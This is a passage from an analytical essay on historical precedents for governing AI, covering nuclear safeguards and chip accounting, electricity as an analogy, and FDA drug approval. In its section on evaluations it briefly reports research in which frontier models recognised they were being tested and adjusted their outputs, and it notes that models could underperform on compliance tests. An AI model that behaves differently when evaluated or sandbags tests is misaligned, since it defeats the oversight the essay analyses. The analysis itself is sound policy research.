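Yet both cases could involve the same model. A company might train it in a guarded data centre and then publish its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Publishing the weights doesn't change what the model can do, but it makes encryption the closest precedent. The lesson then changes from building an international agency to being careful about controls.

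The scores are open to argument. The downloadable model gets a "no" on barriers because people who download it can adapt it cheaply, but anyone who wants to train a rival from scratch still needs a data centre. If that counts as a high barrier, the downloadable model matches nuclear technology and encryption equally well, on three attributes each. Vermeer's scores for the older technologies also involve choices. He scores genetic engineering as not dual use because he describes policy at the time of Asilomar and treats biological weapons separately. The internet and encryption both run on computer hardware, but he gives only the internet a "yes" for controllable physical assets.

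A close match doesn't establish that a policy will work, either. Vermeer doesn't want governments to treat accessible, dangerous AI as they treated encryption, because that went badly. He prefers the approach taken to genetic engineering, which matches the downloadable AI model on only two attributes. By his own account, genetic engineering differed from AI in that geneticists worked with cell cultures and human subjects under strict laws and broadly agreed on the risks. Both differences look like support factors for what happened at Asilomar, so the approach he prefers may lack the conditions it needs when applied to AI.

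Comparing AI with more technologies would not solve this. Vermeer notes that the description he uses to recommend nuclear governance could also fit automated vehicles, and few people would regulate cars through something like the IAEA. Four yes-or-no questions have only sixteen possible sets of answers, so a researcher with a long enough list of technologies would find several exact matches for almost any description of AI. More questions would make exact matches rarer, but the researcher would then have to decide which questions mattered most, which requires knowing what made each policy work.

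### Electricity and slow diffusion

Comparing AI with electricity, which is not among Vermeer's four technologies, leads to different advice. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies how new technologies affect the rivalry between great powers. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that a general-purpose technology such as electricity has a major effect only when it spreads to the people who could use it. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) says the book's central claim is that countries rise by adopting such technologies broadly rather than by dominating a few leading industries. A government that accepts this for AI should worry less about who trains the best model and more about whether hospitals, factories and offices can use one.

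According to *Engines of power* (2023), an article on electricity, AI and military power, people often mention this comparison without seriously examining it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since based a general view of AI on it. They use "normal" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how to treat it. They count even technologies that transform society, such as electricity and the internet, as normal.

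In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI affects society only after people have turned new methods into products, learned to use the products and reorganised their work around them. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the early steps with a language model, a code editor built on it and individuals who use AI to create simple apps. He illustrates the last step, which is slow, with the electrification of factories. Owners gained most from electric motors once they had rearranged their factories around them, which took decades. Better motors did not remove the need for this rearrangement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI models won't remove the need to reorganise work.

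They derive two main policies from this view: help AI spread, and make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains what resilience would involve. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get help finding their security flaws, more organisations would pay outsiders to report such flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders better. They argue against non-proliferation, which would eventually require governments to license models and restrict downloadable ones. They do not oppose every control, however. They call export controls on chips a modest intervention, and they think government evaluations before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare.

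Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly. On their view, the quick improvement in AI models in 2026 does not count against comparing AI with electricity, which took decades to have its full effect. Before then, they had written in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence about adoption and its effects can test the comparison.

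Such evidence gave them some support in the first half of 2026. In May, the journalist Derek Thompson discussed their argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, he agrees with them about jobs, because economic growth has been average, unemployment is below five per cent, and employment and wages are rising even in occupations that seemed vulnerable. But about a year of data can't distinguish a slow technology from a fast one that is still at an early stage. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, similarly argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI belongs with past technologies.

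Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about dangerous uses of AI, where speed matters more. He expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many new areas, with risks that even its developers don't foresee. In their reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Electricity is therefore a precedent for their claims about the economy but not for those about misuse.

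Rapid progress also makes resilience harder to achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor write that adversaries can match the best models within months, and conclude that non-proliferation would delay them only briefly. But if that is right, hospitals and power grids have only those months to prepare, and they admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work this would take. A delay of a few months could be valuable or nearly worthless, depending on how defenders use it.

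AI could progress faster if AI systems were able to improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology and a better design wouldn't remove them. They may be right, but we can't confirm this from the history of electricity, because generators didn't help design their successors or reorganise the factories that used them.

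On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a narrower precedent from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems, so the tools improved security overall. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition was painful and that attackers had the advantage for a time. This precedent is much more relevant than electricity to the question of whether to restrict models, because it concerns what happens when attackers and defenders get the same tool.

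The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the policy conclusions drawn from treating AI as a normal technology may be correct for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. If people who disagree about whether AI is like electricity can support the same policy, the comparison probably matters less to the case for that policy than its prominence suggests.

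### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI (though his table has 56 rows) and what each emphasises to policymakers. He groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. Among the analogies about use, comparing AI to nuclear weapons, as a "critical strategic asset", draws attention to races between states and the spread of the technology, while comparing it to electricity, as a "generally enabling technology", draws attention to industry and inequality.

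The total somewhat overstates how many historical precedents there are to choose from, because entries such as "black box", "agent" and "hype" are ways of talking about AI, not precedents with a past policy that a government could copy. They still affect which precedents seem relevant, since someone who thinks of AI as software will look in different places from someone who thinks of it as a weapon.

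The choice of comparison can have legal consequences. American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. Maas explains that a chatbot's developer might get some of that protection if courts treat the chatbot like a search engine, but could be liable for what it produces if they decide that it creates its own content. Lawyers have also compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different implications under the laws of war.

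However, a metaphor doesn't fully determine what people conclude. Maas describes a 2011 study in which most participants favoured law-and-order responses to crime, whether they had read about it as a "beast" or a "virus". The majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to measures like those used in public health.

Maas argues that a metaphor can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and he doesn't want to ban analogies or pick the best one. Even if that is true, a prediction drawn from a metaphor can be wrong, and one of his own examples shows how. People who want AI developers to publish their models sometimes cite computer security, where disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders because they can then repair the software. Maas warns that this may not hold for AI, because some misuse exploits weaknesses in society that are much harder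 to fix. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor's precedent is a better guide to AI that finds flaws in software than to AI that deceives people, whose vulnerability to deception can't be fixed with a software update.

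## Nuclear safeguards and the proposal for an AI inspectorate

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states that forgo nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check on them get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The IAEA's system of checks is called safeguards. An AI inspectorate could copy this system without copying the treaty or the rest of the agency.

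### How safeguards work

The IAEA set out the procedure in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), its template for agreements with the treaty's non-nuclear members. Safeguards under the template aim to detect in good time if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use, and to deter states from doing so through the risk of early detection.

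The process starts with a declaration in which the state tells the IAEA which facilities hold nuclear material, how they are laid out and how much each one holds. Mines and ore processing are exempt. A state can lie, but Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the lie then has to be much more detailed, which makes it easier to disprove. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the intended use as acid filtration.

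Each facility's operator keeps accounts for every area in which material is stored or processed, and takes stock at the end of each period. Inspectors then look at one figure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg, it should hold 105 kg. If the operator finds only 104 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. The template requires the IAEA to state this figure for each area, along with its margin of error.

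Measuring all the material again at every visit would be slow and expensive. Inspectors therefore put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras where material is stored. If the seals are intact and the recordings show that nobody touched the material, the previous measurement still holds.

To check the accounts, inspectors count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Baker explains that they make quick, rough measurements of many containers, which would reveal a large removal from a few of them. They also make more sensitive measurements of randomly chosen containers, which would reveal small removals from many. Officials from the state may accompany the inspectors but may not interfere.

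If the figures are inconsistent, the IAEA asks the state for an explanation and may repeat the measurements. It can then report the case to its 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council if the agency can't verify that nothing was diverted, even without proof of diversion. Baker finds that in practice the agency seems to reserve such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. The IAEA has few powers beyond this. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency supplies information to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, and to member states, which can impose their own sanctions.

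### How much the accounts can miss

The IAEA tries to detect the loss of significant quantities of nuclear material, not every missing gram. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount at which the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Baker reports that critics consider these amounts too high and think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much.

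The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The glossary gives seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide and similar compounds, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match these conversion times. Baker gives the usual interval between inspections as one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Even monthly inspections could come too late for plutonium metal if the state had prepared everything else in advance.

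Measurement error is a bigger problem at large plants that process powders and liquids. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the annual balance has an uncertainty (a standard error) of 1 per cent, or 80 kg. Even if nobody has taken anything, the material unaccounted for will rarely be exactly zero. Inspectors who accept a false alarm one year in twenty would set the alarm at 1.65 times the uncertainty, which is 132 kg. But a real loss of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be 3.3 times the uncertainty:

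3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg = 33 significant quantities

A loss of 8 kg would trigger the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than no loss would. These numbers are only illustrative. Better measurement would shrink the detectable loss in proportion, but to detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, the plant would have to reduce its measurement uncertainty to about 0.03 per cent of what it handles in a year.

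Taking stock more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. With monthly balances and the same 1 per cent error, the smallest detectable loss falls to about 22 kg. It helps less if somebody removes a little each month, because the error from instruments that are always biased in the same direction still adds up to 80 kg over the year. The IAEA's glossary lists hiding a diversion within the material unaccounted for as a known concealment method, along with using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant during inspections.

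At a plant like this, inspectors have to use seals, cameras and checks on the building's design to make up for what they can't detect from the accounts. Complete fuel assemblies in storage are much easier to check, because inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers.

### The record

As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these agreements, and none has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the treaty. Baker counts seven members that pursued them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia.

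The clean record at declared facilities could mean that safeguards deter diversion, but a state that wanted a bomb could also avoid inspectors by building a secret facility, as Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all did. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor. It cancelled the plan because American-led bombing had destroyed other equipment it needed, so deterrence doesn't explain that case. Safeguards probably made declared facilities a less attractive source of material, but that doesn't show that they prevented weapons programmes.

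North Korea is the best example of inspectors catching a false declaration. In 1992, the first inspections under a new agreement showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. After diplomacy failed, North Korea left the treaty in 2003, using a clause that lets any member withdraw at 90 days' notice, and acquired nuclear weapons. The inspections had worked as intended, but the treaty still failed to prevent this outcome.

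Inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme altogether. Before 1991, part of it operated in buildings next to the declared ones they visited, and the outside world found out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The agreements of the time gave the IAEA very little power to look for undeclared facilities. Baker lists several reasons experts have offered for this gap. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought most states couldn't build a complete fuel cycle, considered wider access politically unacceptable, and knew of no good way to search. The experts usually cite little evidence for these explanations.

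After the problems in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. States that adopt it must also report on mines, on nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and on the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit almost any location at short notice and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary, and many states still had not adopted it when Baker wrote.

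Baker notes that the strongest version of safeguards has had no known major failure, but hardly any states have tested it. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme with an additional protocol in force, and inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites there. In 2021, 132 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

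The inspectors also depend on others to tell them where to look. They have investigated secret nuclear facilities in four states. They learned of the facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq the Security Council gave them special powers after the war.

Wasil and colleagues compared the IAEA with four other arrangements: the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use technology. One of their main lessons is that verification is essential. They contrast the nuclear and chemical inspectorates with the biological convention, which has no inspectors and failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme that defectors later exposed.

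Their own cases suggest a narrower lesson, that inspectors with a mandate can confirm a violation once others have revealed it. In their account, an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret programme in 2002, although Baker cites analysts who think American intelligence had tipped off the IAEA first. Either way, routine inspection discovered neither Iran's programme nor the Soviet one. But the IAEA could then send inspectors to Iran, who confirmed that it had broken its obligations, whereas nobody had a mandate to do that in the Soviet Union. Verification didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons. The biological convention may lack verification partly because biological research is hard to inspect without exposing trade secrets, which was why the United States rejected one proposed method.

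The best-supported claim for safeguards is therefore that they turn a suspicion into a finding that other states will believe. Baker suggests something similar when he asks why the IAEA should investigate a site that intelligence agencies already know about. Governments decide what happens after the finding. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the IAEA Board's June 2025 resolution finding Iran in breach came years after the violations.

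### Counting chips

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, worked out how an international organisation could keep similar accounts of advanced AI chips. States would report the location and unique identifier of every such chip and of the machines that make them. Data-centre-quality chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage or disposal facilities, or in transit between them. Inspectors would choose identifiers at random, and the operator would have to show them the matching chips.

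In one respect this would be easier than safeguarding plutonium, because chips, like fuel assemblies, come in whole numbers. Suppose an operator has declared N chips, of which M are missing. A chip picked at random is in place with probability 1 − M/N. To have a probability p of discovering at least one missing chip, inspectors need to check approximately

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

chips. If the operator has declared a million and secretly moved 10,000, checking about 230 gives a 90 per cent chance of finding out. This assumes that nobody can forge the identifiers, since otherwise the operator could leave cheap substitutes behind.

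It is harder to say how many missing chips should cause concern. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. The language model PaLM, which Google described in 2022, used about 6,000 chips for two months, the equivalent of 1,000 chips for a year. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips. The number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as chips and algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays fairly stable because it depends on physics. The inspectorate would therefore have to keep revising its significant quantity, and each revision would be open to political argument.

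Inspectors also need a reliable count of what existed before they started keeping accounts. North Korea's false declaration concerned plutonium it had processed before inspections began, and an AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty with chips that companies sold before the register existed, including any that smugglers had already moved. This problem should shrink with time, because chips become obsolete much faster than plutonium decays.

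Baker proposes monitoring chip factories to stop new chips from disappearing. One method comes from the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles, which let each side station monitors permanently beside a few of the other's missile assembly plants to check what came out. This method might suit chip factories because there are so few suppliers. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods controlled by nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. However, the New START treaty of 2010 dropped permanent monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

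Secret data centres would be harder to detect. Centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can find by swabbing surfaces, but Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. Inspectors could use satellite images, records of equipment purchases and information from insiders. A very large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and demand for electricity, but its owner could claim that it is used for something else. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on intelligence agencies at least as much as the IAEA does.

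Baker also made rough estimates of the cost. The IAEA was carrying out about 2,900 field inspections a year, and estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000. Even if there were 2.5 billion relevant chips, far more than existed at the time, inspectors would need to check between 58,000 and 580,000 a year, compared with perhaps 140,000 items in nuclear stocktaking. He put the lost production at 0.006 per cent of the world economy, against 0.002 per cent for nuclear inspections. These figures depend on guesses about how long an inspection interrupts work, and he warns that they aren't robust predictions. Still, on these estimates, cost alone doesn't seem a good reason to dismiss the idea.

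### Knowing what the chips compute

A register shows where the chips are, but to enforce a limit on training, inspectors must also know what the chips are doing. A chip in a declared data centre would look the same to a visitor whether it was running a permitted service or training a forbidden model. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem at enrichment plants, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but they can sample the uranium. Baker says nuclear arms control has no obvious counterpart to verifying what software or hardware has done.

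Belfield proposes building the verification into the chips, for example as a log of their activity that reveals tampering. He relies on Yonadav Shavit's proposals for checking large training runs through the hardware. In a related idea that Belfield attributes to Shavit, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work. Both ideas still need research, and an inspectorate with only the register could not enforce a limit on training.

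Developers would also worry that inspectors might steal their secrets. The nuclear precedent is more encouraging here, because states have accepted inspectors close to very sensitive equipment when the method limited what the inspectors could learn. Under New START, soldiers opened the front of a missile but kept a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their missile bases were.

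Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. By "managed" he means that at least one nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater difficulty and still succeeded. The weakness of this test is that different systems overcame different difficulties. The IAEA inspects hundreds of commercial facilities, but mostly in countries without nuclear weapons, while the missile treaties covered the arsenals of two rivals but far fewer sites. An AI treaty might have to deal with commercial secrecy, military rivalry and worldwide accounting all at once, and no nuclear system shows that states would accept that combination.

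His advice to start small has better support. The first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. States then extended them to all declared facilities and, in the 1990s, to the search for undeclared ones. Short-notice inspections, now routine, would once have seemed an unacceptable violation of sovereignty. Changes the IAEA could adopt by majority vote came much faster than those each country's legislature had to ratify, so an AI inspectorate should probably have broad formal powers from the start. However, the biggest improvement came only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb, and it would be risky to count on an equally harmless AI failure to prompt reform.

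### The case for an agency, and what evaluations can't prove

Belfield makes a detailed case for an International AI Agency. He starts with national regulation of training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Governments would require companies to give notice of such runs, assess the risks and report on how they use large data centres. The agency would help align these national rules and monitor whether countries followed them. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI.

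A second agreement, which Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, would provide the incentive by letting a country import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain, with chips in place of reactors and fuel. The incentive works only while countries can't get comparable chips elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this will last.

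Belfield mainly argues that frontier training is easy to detect, measurable and concentrated. It needs huge data centres and a steady supply of new chips, so an agency could focus on five to ten companies. The argument is good because it identifies the features that nuclear accountancy depends on and looks for them in AI. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if more computing power stopped producing better models, algorithms became significantly more efficient, or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

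Rost objects that the IAEA's strength comes from physical measurement. Inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of material, and they don't have to be as capable as what they inspect. AI inspectors would have to rely on evaluations, which test a model for particular abilities. An evaluation can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because the model may fail when testers ask in the wrong way. Rost also cites research in which frontier models recognised with up to 80 per cent accuracy that they were being evaluated, and adjusted their outputs. He warns that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution without the knowledge it is based on unless it solves this problem.

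The IAEA can't prove a negative either. Its most favourable conclusion about a country is that it has found no indication of diversion or of undeclared material and activities. But at a declared plant it can estimate how much material could go missing without being detected. In the example above, a loss of more than 264 kg would probably have triggered the alarm. An evaluator who finds no dangerous ability in a model has no comparable figure for how much the test might have missed. This is the most important difference between the two kinds of inspection, and it would remain even if governments gave AI inspectors unlimited access.

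The strength of Rost's objection depends on the rule. If a treaty limits the computing power a developer may use, inspectors need accounts of chips and records of their use, and evaluations hardly matter. Baker gives two other possible rules. One would require training to stop when a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level on an agreed test. Rost's objection applies fully to this rule, because a developer could formally comply with a model that underperforms on the test. The other would require particular safety measures during the training of models for autonomous weapons. Inspectors might be able to check this from training records, but nobody has yet shown that they could do so without seeing secrets.

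A limit on computing power avoids the problem of evaluations, but it doesn't measure risk directly. Belfield explains that governments use computing power as a stand-in for risk because they often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. An inspectorate that enforced the limit perfectly could still miss a dangerous model that needed less computing power than the limit.

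### What people mean by "an IAEA for AI"

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" usually refers to much more than safeguards. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international authority, modeled on the IAEA, that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them. Safeguards inspectors only inspect and audit, and only to find out where nuclear material has gone. National regulators decide whether a reactor is safe enough to operate, as Rost points out.

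Belfield's agency is also a collection of functions. It would first run evaluations, then build on the network of government AI safety institutes, develop common standards at international summits, monitor compliance, and finally trial inspections of data centres. There may be good political reasons for this order, but it means that for years the "IAEA for AI" would do almost nothing that resembles nuclear accountancy. Rost reports that the network of institutes has weakened since Belfield wrote, after the United States withdrew from joint testing.

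In the nuclear field, different bodies perform the functions that these proposals combine.

| Function proposed for an AI agency | Who performs it for nuclear technology |
|---|---|
| Check accounts and inspect sites | IAEA inspectors, under safeguards agreements |
| Decide whether a particular system is safe to operate | National regulators |
| Withhold key equipment from countries that don't comply | The governments of supplier countries |
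| Share peaceful benefits | The IAEA, in work separate from safeguards |
| Punish violations | The Security Council and individual governments |

Evidence about one function doesn't support the others. The discovery of North Korea's false declaration is evidence for accountancy, but it isn't evidence about whether an international body could judge the safety of an AI model. A proposal that relies on the IAEA's reputation for all five functions is a whole-technology analogy, even though it names a single institution.

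The analogy also hides a problem with the two countries that lead in AI. The United States and China are both among the five recognised nuclear powers, which accept safeguards only voluntarily. The IAEA's conclusions about those five for 2024 covered only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The nuclear powers' offers to open their commercial plants helped persuade other countries to accept inspections, which those countries feared would put their industries at a disadvantage. But the offers were never a check on the nuclear powers' weapons. As permanent members of the Security Council, the United States and China could also veto any Council action against them.

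For an agreement between these two countries, the American and Soviet missile treaties are a closer precedent than the IAEA. Each side inspected the other directly, and Baker finds only one allegation of a serious secret violation across the three treaties with extensive inspections. But the inspections lasted only while both governments wanted them. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

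A national inspectorate would avoid most of these difficulties. A government that limits training by companies on its own territory can give inspectors a legal right of entry and punish violations in its own courts, so it needs neither a treaty nor the Security Council. It could start with a register of chips and random checks of large data centres, the parts of the nuclear procedure that transfer most directly. It would still have to rely on new technology, rather than the IAEA's experience, to tell what the chips had computed.

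## Drug approval phases and the proposal to license AI models

An inspectorate that knew how much computing power every company used still couldn't tell which of their models were dangerous. A government could forbid companies to release a model until tests showed it was acceptably safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this power over medicines, and people who want AI to be licensed often cite it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, names the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic as public supporters of the idea.

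### How the FDA approves a drug

Before testing a new drug on people, a company must send the FDA its animal studies, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trials. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, reviewers then have 30 days to decide whether the trials may begin. They can put a study on hold if, for example, volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators aren't qualified. They rarely do this, and more often suggest improvements. The trials then go through three phases.

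| Phase | Who takes part | How long it lasts | What researchers mainly want to learn | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, usually healthy | Several months | What dose people can tolerate, and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about side effects, and early signs of whether the drug works | About 33% |
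| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps patients, and what less common side effects it has | 25–30% |

Phase 2 tests a drug on a few hundred patients, which is too few to show that it helps. Even after a good result, the company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it applies to sell the drug.

The application must contain all the company's data, including any from studies abroad. Once it is complete, reviewers have six to ten months to decide, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. Doctors and statisticians review the clinical results, pharmacologists review the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld data. The FDA also inspects the factories that will make the drug. A senior official makes the final decision. If the agency asks for more studies, the company can carry them out or give up. It can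 also appeal against the FDA's decisions.

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, which the label describes. Meadows (2006) explains in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, an article in the FDA's own magazine, that trials can't reveal every effect of a drug. The agency therefore keeps collecting reports of harm after the drug goes on sale. It can change the label, limit the drug's use or, in rare cases, take the drug off the market.

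### Why companies produce the evidence

Companies, not the FDA, run these trials and pay for them, because they can't sell the drug otherwise. Approval regulation works through this incentive, which American lawmakers took more than half a century to create.

Under the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, a company could sell a medicine without sending the government any information, and officials had to prove that its label was false. After 1912 they could also act against false claims of a cure, but only if they proved that the seller intended to defraud. Meadows describes how Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman, sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury ruled in his favour.

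In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and 107 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. However, approval was automatic if the FDA didn't act in time, and *Certified Safe* gives the limit as 60 days.

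The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 also required companies to provide substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. A drug now stayed off the market while the FDA had unanswered questions about it.

The power to refuse approval also gives officials influence over the evidence companies collect. According to an FDA history, the 1938 law didn't specify which tests a company had to do, but officials could block a drug or delay it by asking for more data, which gave them some room to negotiate over how companies studied it. Companies still have wide latitude in designing trials and may ignore the agency's advice, but they then risk spending years on a trial that reviewers won't accept.

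Thalidomide provides unusually good evidence that this power can protect people. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the German sleeping pill off the American market. In Western Europe, women who had taken it gave birth to thousands of malformed babies, whereas *Certified Safe* attributes 17 abnormal births in the United States to the drug. Because regulators handled the same drug differently in the same years, we can see roughly what would have happened without Kelsey's refusal. Nuclear safeguards offer no comparison this clear. But thalidomide is only one drug, and Kelsey acted under the 1938 law, before Congress required proof of efficacy, so the case supports the power to refuse or delay a drug but not that later requirement.

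The evidence for the efficacy requirement is less direct. Meadows quotes Steven Galson, then head of the FDA's drug centre, who said that many drugs sold before 1962 were ineffective for their labelled uses. Galson was not a neutral judge of his own agency, but it is hard to dispute that companies now run controlled trials that few ran before. It is harder to tell whether patients are better off overall, because those who would benefit from a good drug have to wait for it. Critics long complained that reviews were too slow, and in 1992 Congress made companies pay fees that funded a 60 per cent increase in review staff.

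Most drugs that enter trials never reach the market. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced about 41,000 industry programmes between 2000 and 2015, each testing one drug for one disease. They found that 13.8 per cent of programmes went from Phase 1 to approval. The rate was 3.4 per cent for cancer and 33.4 per cent for vaccines against infectious diseases.

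Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined published estimates and got a lower figure, about 9 per cent for the 2010s. Several of them work for organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and a high failure rate helps their case. But multiplying the FDA's shares in the table above gives an even lower figure, 6 to 7 per cent. Wong and colleagues think their higher figure may reflect how they filled in missing trials.

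Most drugs fail before the company applies for approval, so none of these numbers measures how often the FDA rejects a drug. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77 per cent of failures to biological reasons, mainly that the drug didn't work well enough or wasn't safe. The other reasons were commercial, strategic or undisclosed. Some companies would have abandoned these drugs anyway, but Barlett's example suggests that others would have sold them. The FDA may therefore have its largest effect on drugs that are never submitted for approval.

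### What a clean trial of 3,000 patients can show

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none of them has a particular serious reaction. The drug may still cause it. If each patient independently has a probability p of the reaction, the chance that all 3,000 escape it is (1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result comes from setting this chance to 5 per cent:

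(1 − p)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If it were higher, the chance of seeing no reactions in a trial of this size would be less than 5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives approximately this upper limit.

The same calculation helps explain why the phases get larger. If 100 people take the drug in Phase 1 without a serious reaction, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 34. At that rate, about 9 of the next 300 people would have one. If none of those 300 does, the highest likely rate falls to about 1 in 100, so a trial of 3,000 might harm 30. At each step, the company exposes more people only after a trial in a smaller group has ruled out the highest rates of serious reactions.

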